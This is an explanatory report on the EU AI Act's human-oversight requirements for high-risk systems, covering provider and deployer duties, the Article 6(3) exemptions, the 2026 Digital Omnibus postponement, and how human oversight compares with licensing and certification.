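# Human oversight in the EU AI Act, compared with central licensing and standards-based certification

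## Background: how the AI Act works and what the alternatives are

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its official name is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and as a regulation it directly binds companies and public bodies in every member state. It covers AI in almost every field, from exam marking to robot-assisted surgery, with stricter requirements for uses that could do more harm. One requirement for uses classed as high-risk is human oversight, which means that people must be able to understand the system while it is in use, override it and stop it.

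Critics think human oversight asks too much of individuals. Some want the organisation that plans to use a system to justify its use first. Others want a public authority to license the system, or an assessor to certify it against technical standards. The Act already contains elements of each approach, so the argument is partly about which safeguard to rely on most.

### Four levels of risk

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the law. Its online overview, *AI Act*, justifies the law on the grounds that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, so a person who misses out on a job or a public benefit may never learn whether they were treated fairly.

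The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level covers uses that the EU considers a clear threat to people's safety, livelihoods or rights, and the Act bans these with some exceptions. The list of banned uses now has nine entries, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the indiscriminate scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The ninth ban, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, began to apply on 2 December 2026.

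Next are high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use only if they meet certain conditions, including human oversight. Below them are limited-risk systems, for which the main duty is transparency. For example, people who talk to a chatbot must be able to tell that it is a machine. All other systems carry minimal risk, and the Act barely regulates them. The Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, in a separate chapter and grades them by capability.

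Under Article 2 of the AI Act, a company outside the EU must comply if it puts a system on the EU market or if the system's output is for use in the EU. The Act does not cover uses that are purely for military, defence or national security purposes, or systems that exist only for scientific research. The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces Article 2 with the latest changes in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

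### What makes a system high-risk

An AI system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is through product safety law. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a component that keeps such a product safe, and the relevant product law requires an assessment by an outside body before sale. The AI in a surgical robot is an example. Lawmakers clarified in 2026 that software that only adds convenience or efficiency to a product does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone.

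The second route is a list of sensitive uses. *Annex III*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. It lists only specific uses within each area. Under employment, it includes tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Under essential services, it includes tools that score people's creditworthiness, but not tools that detect financial fraud. It also includes systems that rank emergency calls and systems that help officials examine asylum claims.

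A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk class if its provider, the company behind it, concludes that it poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights. The reason might be that the system performs only a narrow procedural task or polishes work that a person has already finished. The provider must record its reasons, register the system and hand over the record if an authority asks for it, but nobody has to approve the conclusion beforehand. The exemption is never open to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate, for example, their work performance, reliability or behaviour. Most tools for ranking job candidates should therefore remain in the high-risk class.

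Both routes depend on the intended purpose, which is the use that the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The same software can therefore be high-risk when offered for one purpose and almost free of rules when offered for another. A checklist for companies, the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, places the question of purpose before the two annexes. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish fuller guidance, but the Commission released its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* as a draft, with a public consultation that ran until 23 July.

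### Providers, deployers and overseers

The Act divides most duties between two parties. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. If a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants and a supermarket chain buys it to hire cashiers, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. A chain that wrote the program for its own use would be both provider and deployer.

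The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer must then choose these overseers, and *Article 26*, in the European Commission's edition, requires that they have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An overseer might be a recruiter, a loan officer or a border guard.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, mentions one hazard of human oversight, "automation bias", which is the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output. This causes harm when a person follows the system despite signs that it is wrong. Providers must help overseers stay aware of this tendency, particularly where a system makes recommendations and a person takes the decision. Much of the disagreement over human oversight is about how strong automation bias is and whether awareness reduces it.

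Public authorities supervise both parties. In each member state, a market surveillance authority checks whether systems on the market comply. The AI Office, a unit of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models and certain AI systems.

### From the 2021 proposal to the 2026 postponement

The Commission published its proposal in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, in which national governments sit, then made several changes. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research briefing, lists the chapter on general-purpose models among them. The two institutions reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023. According to the documentation site europeansources.info, Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The Act appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August 2024.

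The Act's rules apply in stages. The first bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and the chapter on general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for products under Annex I. Companies were supposed to have technical standards explaining how to comply before the high-risk rules applied, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines for these in April and August 2025. Member states were also late in setting up authorities to enforce the rules.

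The European Commission responded on 19 November 2025 with its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. Most people call it the Digital Omnibus on AI; an omnibus is a law that amends several others at once. It delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. It also largely removed machinery from the Act's direct application and required the Commission to add matching AI requirements to the EU's machinery law instead.

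The postponement covers both the article on human oversight and the deployer's duty to appoint overseers. These provisions are law but do not yet apply. No authority has been able to enforce them, so evidence about how well this kind of oversight works has to come from other settings.

If a provider has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, the European Union lets it keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hiring tool that reaches the market in November 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules for years. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

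### In the loop, on the loop, in command

"Human oversight" can describe quite different arrangements. In 2019, the European Commission published guidelines from an expert group that list three ways to achieve it: a human in the loop, a human on the loop and a human in command.

A human in the loop takes part in each decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares this person to a gate, because the process yields no decision without their contribution. A human on the loop supervises a process that would otherwise finish on its own, and can step in to change or stop the result. The difference may be no bigger than a default setting. Suppose a hiring tool drafts a rejection letter. If a recruiter must click before it goes out, the recruiter is in the loop, however routine the click. If it goes out after an hour unless the recruiter objects, the recruiter is on the loop.

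On-the-loop supervision does not have to happen at the moment of decision. Baum and Laux include periodic review, such as a weekly audit of the logs, which comes too late to change the decisions under review but can improve later ones. They also include limits that a person sets in advance and revises with experience. For example, a person cannot correct a self-driving car's emergency braking as it happens, but can adjust how readily the brakes respond.

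A human in command, or over the loop, decides whether to use the system and for what purposes. In the hiring example, this is the personnel director who buys the tool, restricts it to certain jobs or gets rid of it. The director may never see an individual application.

Oversight under the Act is mainly on-the-loop. Baum and Laux describe this as a demanding form because overseers need the preparation and capacity to intervene effectively, not just a position from which they could intervene. By contrast, lawyers widely read an older EU rule, the data protection law's restriction on purely automated decisions, as requiring someone in the loop. The AI Act also puts people in the loop for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, where two people must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. One person can hold both roles. A recruiter who approves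 every rejection may also be responsible for noticing when the tool starts to go wrong, and Baum and Laux argue that designers have to plan for this overlap.

### Institutional oversight, licensing and certification

Human oversight, central licensing and standards-based certification differ in who checks an AI system, when they check it, and what happens if the system fails the check. With human oversight, the overseer checks the system while it is running and responds to a failure by overriding the output or stopping the system.

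Under institutional oversight, an organisation or a public body reviews whether a system should be used at all and on what terms, so the person who handles each case does not have to decide this. The review takes place before first use and ideally again later. If use of the system is not justified, the organisation changes or abandons its plans. The Act contains a mild form of this. Under *Article 27*, in the European Commission's edition, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess how a high-risk system from Annex III could affect fundamental rights before they first use it, unless the system is for critical infrastructure. So must firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. They send the results to the market surveillance authority, but the article does not require them to wait for its approval. An ordinary private employer with a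 hiring tool does not have to make this assessment.

Under a licensing system, an activity is illegal until a public authority permits it. The authority checks in advance, may attach conditions to the permit, and can withdraw it if the holder breaks them. Proposals for AI licences usually concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The Act has no such licence. Its nearest equivalent applies to police forces that want to identify people in public places in real time by their faces or other biometric data. According to the text in Osborne Clarke, each such use needs prior authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority. In an emergency, the police may begin first and apply within 24 hours, but if authorisation is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results. The authorisation covers one operation and does not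 determine whether the software's maker may sell it to others.

Certification is a statement by an assessor that a system, or the organisation behind it, meets a published standard. The assessor is often a private body with technical expertise, and the check usually happens before sale, sometimes followed by later inspections. A product without a certificate cannot be sold if the law requires one; otherwise it can be, but is less attractive to buyers. The Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's own requirements, before any high-risk system goes on sale. Under *Article 43*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers do this check themselves for seven of the eight areas in Annex III. Independent organisations, which the Act calls notified bodies, assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside inspection.

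Several of these safeguards can apply to a single system. When a bank buys credit-scoring software, the provider has to assess the software before selling it, the bank has to assess its effects on customers' rights before using it, and someone at the bank has to oversee it from then on. No public authority has to give permission at any stage. Licensing would add that step. Outside certification would replace the provider's assessment of its own product. Under stronger institutional oversight, the bank would have to justify its use of the software to the authority, which could reject the justification, instead of just notifying the authority of its assessment.

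## What the Act requires

Article 14 contains the main rule on human oversight, but it applies to the provider, who has usually sold the system before anyone oversees it. The deployer's duties are in Articles 26 and 27. Article 86 gives rights to people affected by a decision, and Article 99 sets the fines.

### A duty to make oversight possible

In the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, Article 14 opens by requiring providers to design and develop high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Providers must meet this requirement before the system reaches the market, so a software company could comply on the day it ships a hiring tool, before any recruiter has looked at a score. Andreas Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, describes this as a capability standard.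 In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), he argues that Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system but does not require a person to be present.

Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers must consider both the intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside that purpose that they could expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a company selling a tool that helps recruiters decide whom to interview can foresee that busy recruiters will start rejecting everyone below a certain score without opening the applications. The company has to account for that in the design.

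Article 14 adds that human oversight matters particularly where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Lawmakers therefore intended oversight to catch risks that the other safeguards miss.

Article 9, on risk management, sets out the order in more detail. The provider must remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for the risks it cannot remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Any risk that remains must be acceptable. On this reading, a provider that knows its hiring tool marks down older applicants must fix the fault if it can, rather than rely on recruiters to correct the scores.

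Article 9 also requires providers to test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. The tests must show that the system complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include human oversight. Providers could therefore have to test whether people can actually oversee the system, though they would choose the metrics and thresholds themselves.

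### Built in by the provider or left to the deployer

Article 14 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context in which people use it. The provider can build measures into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of a hiring tool might build in a display of the passages in an application that lowered the candidate's score, or specify that the employer should have a second recruiter reread one in twenty rejected applications. The provider may leave all the measures to the employer if that is enough for the risks involved.

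The employer learns what to do from the instructions for use. Under Article 13, these must describe the oversight measures, including any technical aids for interpreting the output. They must also cover the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. This information affects how useful an overseer can be. For example, a recruiter who does not know that a tool is less reliable for people with career breaks has little reason to recheck their applications.

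Deployers must take steps to ensure that they follow the instructions. However, Article 26, in the European Commission's edition, lets deployers organise their own resources and activities when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. These two rules could conflict. If the instructions call for one trained recruiter for every 200 applications a day, an employer might argue that it can decide its own staffing. The article does not make clear whether the employer would be right.

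### Five things an overseer must be able to do

The most detailed part of Article 14 is its fourth paragraph. Providers must supply the system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

- Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor how it works, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. A recruiter should be able to notice, for instance, that a tool has suddenly stopped shortlisting anyone who trained abroad.
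- Remain aware of automation bias, particularly if the system provides information or recommendations for decisions that people take.
- Interpret the output correctly, taking into account the tools and methods available. A score of 70 could mean a 70% chance of success in the job or a better result than 70% of applicants, and the recruiter needs to know which.
- Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
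- Intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, using a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A provider can build override and stop functions, and an assessor can test them. The stop function can still be difficult to design. Pausing a hiring tool causes at most a delay, but a surgical robot that switches off during an operation could injure the patient, so its designers have to work out how it can stop safely.

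Understanding, awareness and interpretation depend partly on the overseer. A provider can offer explanations, training material and warnings, but it cannot guarantee that a tired or inexperienced person will use them well. The article therefore requires the provider to *enable* overseers to do these things. The requirement is weakest for automation bias, where overseers must be able to remain aware of the tendency, but the provider does not have to show that awareness helps them resist it.

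### Two people for remote biometric identification

Article 14 sets a minimum number of people for oversight only for remote biometric identification systems. The deployer may not act on a match from such a system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The wording is stricter here than in the rest of the article because the oversight measures must *ensure* that this happens.

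The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit this category to systems intended to identify people, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. A border gate that only compares a traveller's face with the photo in their passport is outside the category, but one that also compares the face with a criminal database is inside it. The Commission justifies the strict treatment on the grounds that technical inaccuracies can lead to biased results and discrimination, for example by age, ethnicity, sex or disability.

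The Act's preamble suggests that the double check need not be very burdensome. The two people can come from the same organisation, one of them can be the system's operator, and it may be enough for the system to log their separate checks. Article 14 does not specify whether the second person may know what the first one concluded. If they do, they may be inclined to agree, and their check would then add less protection than an independent one.

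The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A police force cannot exempt itself, because the exemption has to come from legislation. But these are also fields where a false match can lead to someone's arrest or removal from the country.

Separate restrictions would still apply to police who search recorded footage rather than live video. Under Article 26, they may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output. When they use such a system to look for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must request authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need authorisation to initially identify a potential suspect on the basis of objective, verifiable facts linked to the offence.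 If authorisation is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data, as with live identification.

### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not define these terms, but they cover more than technical skill. A recruiter who understands a hiring tool but needs a manager's signature to overrule it may lack authority. A recruiter who is free to overrule it but has 2,000 applications to review by Friday may lack support.

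The organisation itself must also monitor the system in line with the instructions. If it has reason to think the system could present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. It must report serious incidents immediately. It must also keep the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months, and ensure that input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative. Banks and other financial institutions fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law.

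These provisions partly answer the criticism that the Act relies too much on individuals. An overseer may be the first to notice a problem, but the employer must act on it and give the overseer enough training and support. However, Article 26 does not require the employer to show beforehand that it has a good reason to use the system.

Article 27 comes closer to this by requiring public bodies and some private firms to carry out a fundamental rights assessment before they first use a system. The assessment must describe how the deployer will implement human oversight in line with the instructions for use, and what it will do if the risks materialise, including its arrangements for internal governance and complaints. A city council that uses AI to assess benefit claims must therefore put its oversight plan in writing. A supermarket chain with a hiring tool must also appoint overseers, but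 Article 27 does not require it to write such a plan.

### The right to an explanation

The Act also requires deployers to inform people affected by high-risk systems, so that those people do not have to rely entirely on the overseer. Deployers of systems listed in Annex III must tell people when a system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

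Article 86 goes further by giving people a right to an explanation of some decisions that deployers base on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain clearly what role the system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. The right does not cover critical infrastructure systems or apply where other EU law already provides it, and EU or national law can create further exceptions.

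The right to an explanation under Article 86 is a useful indirect check on oversight. To answer truthfully, an employer has to find out whether a recruiter considered the application or simply accepted the score. But the applicant has to ask, and the explanation comes after the decision. Article 86 does not itself oblige the deployer to change the outcome. Data protection law separately restricts decisions made without human involvement.

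The 2026 amendments postponed the classification rules and the duties of providers and deployers, but not Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It is doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines which systems are high-risk will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Fines

A provider that breaches Article 14, or a deployer that breaches Article 26, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, and the 2026 amendments extended this to small mid-caps, the next size up. The fines apply to organisations, not to the recruiter or loan officer whom a deployer appoints as overseer. Each member state decides whether and how far its public authorities can be fined.

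Articles 27 and 86 are not on the list of provisions that carry these fines. Member states must still set penalties for breaches of the Act in general, so the penalty for skipping an impact assessment or refusing to give an explanation could vary by country.

The amendments changed this for systems under the AI Office. With some exceptions, such as AI in regulated products, the Office now has sole responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The Office can fine companies for breaching any provision that applies to these systems, even if the general list omits that provision. It can also impose daily penalties to make a company submit to an inspection or take corrective action. It can use these powers against a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to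 the provider's corporate group.

### When a system escapes the oversight duty

None of these duties apply to a system that is not high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a system listed in Annex III can be exempt from the high-risk class if it meets at least one of four conditions. Each condition describes a way software can contribute to human work without materially influencing the decision. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission interprets the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

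| Condition in Article 6(3) | Would probably qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents as "useful" or "less useful", or ranking them |
| Improving the result of completed human work | Flagging errors or contradictions in a finished text | Checking a decision and proposing a substantially different one |
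| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Showing officials where a completed decision differs from earlier ones | Replacing the original assessment without proper human review |
| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefit claim | Recommending whether to grant the claim |

If a system meets one of the conditions, the provider does not have to separately assess how much risk remains. A provider cannot avoid the rules by splitting a hiring tool into modules that each look harmless, because the Commission would assess them as a single system if their combined output materially influences decisions about individuals. The same applies to AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose.

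The ban on exempting systems that profile people can also apply to tools that check human decisions. The draft gives the example of software that compares recruiters' decisions with earlier ones to find inconsistencies. Such software would normally be a candidate for exemption, but if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it profiles them, and the provider cannot use the exemption.

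A market surveillance authority can later examine the provider's classification, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules and impose a penalty if the provider misclassified the system to avoid them. Until then, the exemption removes the provider's duty to design for oversight and the deployer's duty to appoint an overseer. This is reasonable if a person does all the work that matters, but it leaves the system without required oversight if the provider has overestimated that person's contribution.

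### A reviewer who cannot change the result

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system falls under the high-risk categories in Annex III, because a reviewer does not change the purpose for which the provider supplies the system. Bauer reads the draft more narrowly, to mean that adding a reviewer does not keep a system out of the high-risk class if the reviewer cannot overturn the output in practice. The Commission treats human oversight as a compliance requirement for high-risk systems.

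One of the draft's examples is a tool that scores and ranks job candidates. Recruiters can review its recommendations, override them or add to them, but the tool is high-risk because its rankings are still a primary input for their decisions. Such a tool must also be high-risk if recruiters can't overrule it. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, warns companies in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) to reassess any tool they have treated as out of scope because it only ranks, filters or prepares material for a human decision.

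Human involvement can still count as evidence that one of the exemptions applies. For example, it might help show that a system only prepares material for an official who then assesses the case independently. For systems that detect departures from past decisions, the draft also says that "proper human review" must be meaningful and comprehensive, and that the reviewer must consider the system's finding together with the factors behind the original decision. The system should therefore provide information about the discrepancy and not just flag it. Review by someone with no power to depart from the system's finding would be unlikely to meet this test.

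If the software in a high-risk system gives reviewers no way to reject its output, the provider has probably breached Article 14. If the software allows rejection but the employer forbids it, the employer has probably failed to give reviewers the authority that Article 26 requires.

The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and had not adopted a final version by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The guidelines are still likely to matter in practice. The law firm Jones Day, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), expects market surveillance authorities to use them as a benchmark, and expects the final version before the high-risk duties apply.

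### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus postponed the oversight rules but left the text of Articles 9, 13, 14, 26 and 86 unchanged, along with the conditions in Article 6(3). It made modest changes to Article 27. In their fundamental rights impact assessments, deployers can now refer to or copy relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment instead of repeating the work, and the AI Office's template must allow for this.

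Other changes to the Act could affect oversight more. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify when some of the Act's requirements will apply only in part to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. It can limit the human oversight requirement, among others, but only where the product law already gives equivalent or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The separate requirements for AI in machinery must apply by 2 August 2028.

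The amendments also weakened a general duty to educate staff about AI. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they have to support its development, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Article 26 still requires people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary competence and training, but their colleagues come only under the weaker rule. This includes a manager who sets the overseers' targets but does not oversee the system personally.

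Providers that use the Article 6(3) exemption now have to submit less information when they register a system in the EU database. The items that lawmakers deleted include a short summary of the grounds for the exemption. An authority can still ask the provider for its full assessment, but journalists and rejected applicants will find it harder to learn why a provider considered its system exempt.

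### What the wording leaves open

The Act does not define "effectively" in the phrase "effectively overseen". Article 14 sets no threshold that would pass a hiring tool whose overseers catch nine in ten serious errors and fail one whose overseers catch one in ten. It also does not require providers or deployers to measure this rate, for example by planting known errors in the work. Article 15 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy, but they do not have to declare how well the system and its overseer perform together, which is what matters to a job applicant.

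The Act also sets no staffing ratio and no minimum time per application, so one person could oversee 50 applications a day or 50,000. A deployer that assigned 50,000 to one recruiter would struggle to argue that it had provided "the necessary support", but the Act does not specify where between these two figures support becomes inadequate.

Other phrases make the duties even more flexible. Providers must build in measures only "when technically feasible", and must give overseers the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could argue that fully explaining every score would be disproportionate for a tool that ranks applicants for weekend jobs. An authority might disagree, but it would have no fixed minimum to cite. In most areas of Annex III, the provider makes the first judgement.

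Some of this vagueness is justified. The same article has to work for exam marking, border control and surgical robots, and a ratio that suited one would make no sense for another. A fixed error-detection rate would also be hard to apply where nobody knows the right answer, as is often true in hiring. EU product law commonly states the goal in legislation and leaves technical detail to standards.

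Most of that detail is still missing. According to the European Parliament's research service, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it concerns quality management. The rest, including the planned standard on human oversight, were still in development. The Commission also intends to publish guidelines on the requirements. The Digital Omnibus extended the scope of these guidelines to include Article 26, so they should address what deployers must do for the people overseeing the systems as well as what providers must build.

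## The case for oversight by the people who use the system

European policymakers settled on human oversight as a principle two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Their case for it rests partly on claims about what people can do, which could be tested against evidence, and partly on value judgments about how institutions ought to treat people.

### From the 2019 guidelines to the 2026 joint statement

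The principle comes from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the High-Level Expert Group on AI published on 8 April 2019. Ó Fathaigh (2019), in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, describes the group as independent, although the Commission set it up. The guidelines were voluntary, and the first of their seven requirements was human agency and oversight, which the experts derived from respect for human autonomy. They wrote that AI systems should support people's autonomy and decision-making, and that this includes allowing for human oversight (quoted in PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight*).

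This requirement was broader than Article 14. In their trial checklist, which *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI* reproduces, the experts first asked organisations about a fundamental rights impact assessment. The Act puts that assessment in a separate article and requires it only of some deployers. The 2019 requirement therefore included part of what critics now want to strengthen.

Lawmakers included the idea in the Act's preamble, which describes AI as a tool that should serve people, respect their dignity and personal autonomy, and remain under appropriate human control. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article on the Polish legal website In Principle, interprets mandatory oversight as a decision to give humans primacy over machines, despite many doubts about whether it would work.

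The Commission's chief scientific advisers and its advisory body on ethics, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, restated the position on 16 November 2026, less than four months after the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. The ethics group's earlier work had informed the 2019 guidelines, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019). In their joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the two groups urge the EU not to compromise existing legislation and to enforce the AI Act effectively. They would let lower-risk applications progress faster, but want stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse.

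The advisers also argue that traditional guard rails are no longer enough. They want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it, and to learn from failures and near misses. The statement shows that human oversight still has support among the Commission's own advisers, but not that it works.

### What the person on the spot knows

An AI system works from the data it receives, and the people who use it often know more. A recruiter may know that a local factory closed last spring, which explains why forty applicants have the same gap in their work history. Baum and Laux give the example of a judge who receives a score for an offender's risk of reoffending and weighs it together with legal reasoning and impressions of the case.

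Monitoring a system and intervening in it require expert judgement, as Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. This is one reason organisations usually choose overseers who know the field. A teacher, for example, is better placed than a software engineer to see that an unusual exam answer is correct.

However, overseers add little if they see the case only as the system presents it. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care clinician who has long worked with software that warns of deteriorating patients. The clinician gradually comes to judge danger by the same signs the software uses, even when overriding a particular alert. Such a clinician might not notice a kind of danger that the software regularly misses.

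Expertise can also fade. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent through practice, and that an AI system takes over the work that gave them this practice. A better system could therefore weaken oversight. An employer could test this by planting the same errors in the work of two groups of recruiters, one that still assesses some applications unaided and one that has only checked the system's scores for a year. If the second group missed more errors, the employer would have to give overseers regular practice to preserve the knowledge that justifies their role.

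### Uses that nobody foresaw

A provider assesses a system before selling it, based on its intended purpose and the misuse the provider can foresee, but circumstances then change. A supermarket chain may start using a tool for ranking cashier applicants to hire bakers, or applicants may arrive with a qualification that did not exist when the provider trained the tool. According to the EU AI Act's *Recital 73*, people should be able to ensure that high-risk systems are used as intended and that their impacts are addressed over their lifecycle. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* finds similar reasoning in the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, which present oversight as a way to deal with misuse and uses outside the intended purpose.

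*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), illustrates the problem with a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the road against a bright sky. The crash supports the claim that designers cannot prepare for every condition. But it also counts against relying on the person present, because the driver was supposed to be supervising the car and did not brake either. The EDPS warns that deployers and the people affected may wrongly assume that human operators will detect every anomaly.

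It is easier to show that a system needs monitoring after release than to show who should do it. A provider that compares records from many customers may find a fault that no single recruiter could see, such as a slight bias against older applicants. A recruiter is better placed to catch a problem that is visible in one file, such as a foreign phone number that the tool has read as a date.

### Stopping an error before it does harm

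Remedying a mistake later is often a poor substitute for stopping it. By the time a rejected applicant wins a complaint, someone else has the job. A family whose benefits stop by mistake may miss a rent payment before its appeal succeeds. Software can also repeat the same error in thousands of cases, so a person who pauses it early can protect everyone still waiting for a decision.

Only one of the kinds of supervision that Baum and Laux distinguish can change the decision at hand, because it lets a person intervene before the decision takes effect. A benefits office can provide this without having anyone watch a screen continuously. If it holds its decisions until an official has reviewed the week's batch, the official can still correct each one. This delays decisions by a few days, which is usually acceptable for a routine claim but not for an emergency payment.

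Whether the argument holds for a given system depends on measurable facts, including how long an error takes to cause harm and how long an overseer needs to notice it and respond. It fails when the harm comes before the overseer can respond, as with a car's emergency braking. Even with enough time, the overseer has to recognise the error. "Can a human overseer catch the machine's mistakes?" discusses the evidence on this.

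### Reaching someone who can change the result

The argument from dignity is that people should not have to accept an important decision about their lives from a machine, with nobody to hear their side. An applicant may have left university to care for a dying parent, and the form may have no box for that. Someone who listens to that explanation and has the power to act on it treats the applicant as a person with reasons, even if they still reject the application.

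The 2019 guidelines connected human agency with people's existing right under data protection law to object to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Where the law permits such decisions under a contract or with consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The right can apply even when a human formally decides. Baum and Laux point to the *SCHUFA* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on the score to decide whether to give a loan.

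The AI Act gives the overseer power to reverse an output but gives the applicant no right to speak to the overseer. *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), by the small nonprofit DG Humana, asks whose agency the joint statement is meant to protect. Its hypothetical example is a housing clerk who oversees a tool that ranks applicants and has forty minutes to review two hundred names, or twelve seconds each. The clerk can move a name up or down the list but cannot see what the ranking left out, and the applicants have no way to tell her. If dignity is the reason for oversight, the Act should also give applicants a way to reach the overseer.

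An accuracy test could not settle the argument from dignity. If a tool makes fewer mistakes than the official it replaces, someone who cares only about correct results would prefer the tool, but someone who thinks people are owed a hearing would still want the official to be available. Many people might reasonably prefer a quick, accurate decision to a conversation with a prejudiced official. Those who want a hearing also need to consider how much time the official has, because a clerk with twelve seconds per applicant cannot provide one.

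### Someone who answers for the decision

Supporters of oversight want an identifiable person who has the authority to act and can explain afterwards what they did. Software cannot apologise, pay compensation or feel obliged to do better. When a decision involves a provider, a deployer and a complicated model, each organisation can blame the other. Faas and colleagues include accountability among the ethical reasons for human oversight, along with preserving human judgement in decisions that affect people's lives.

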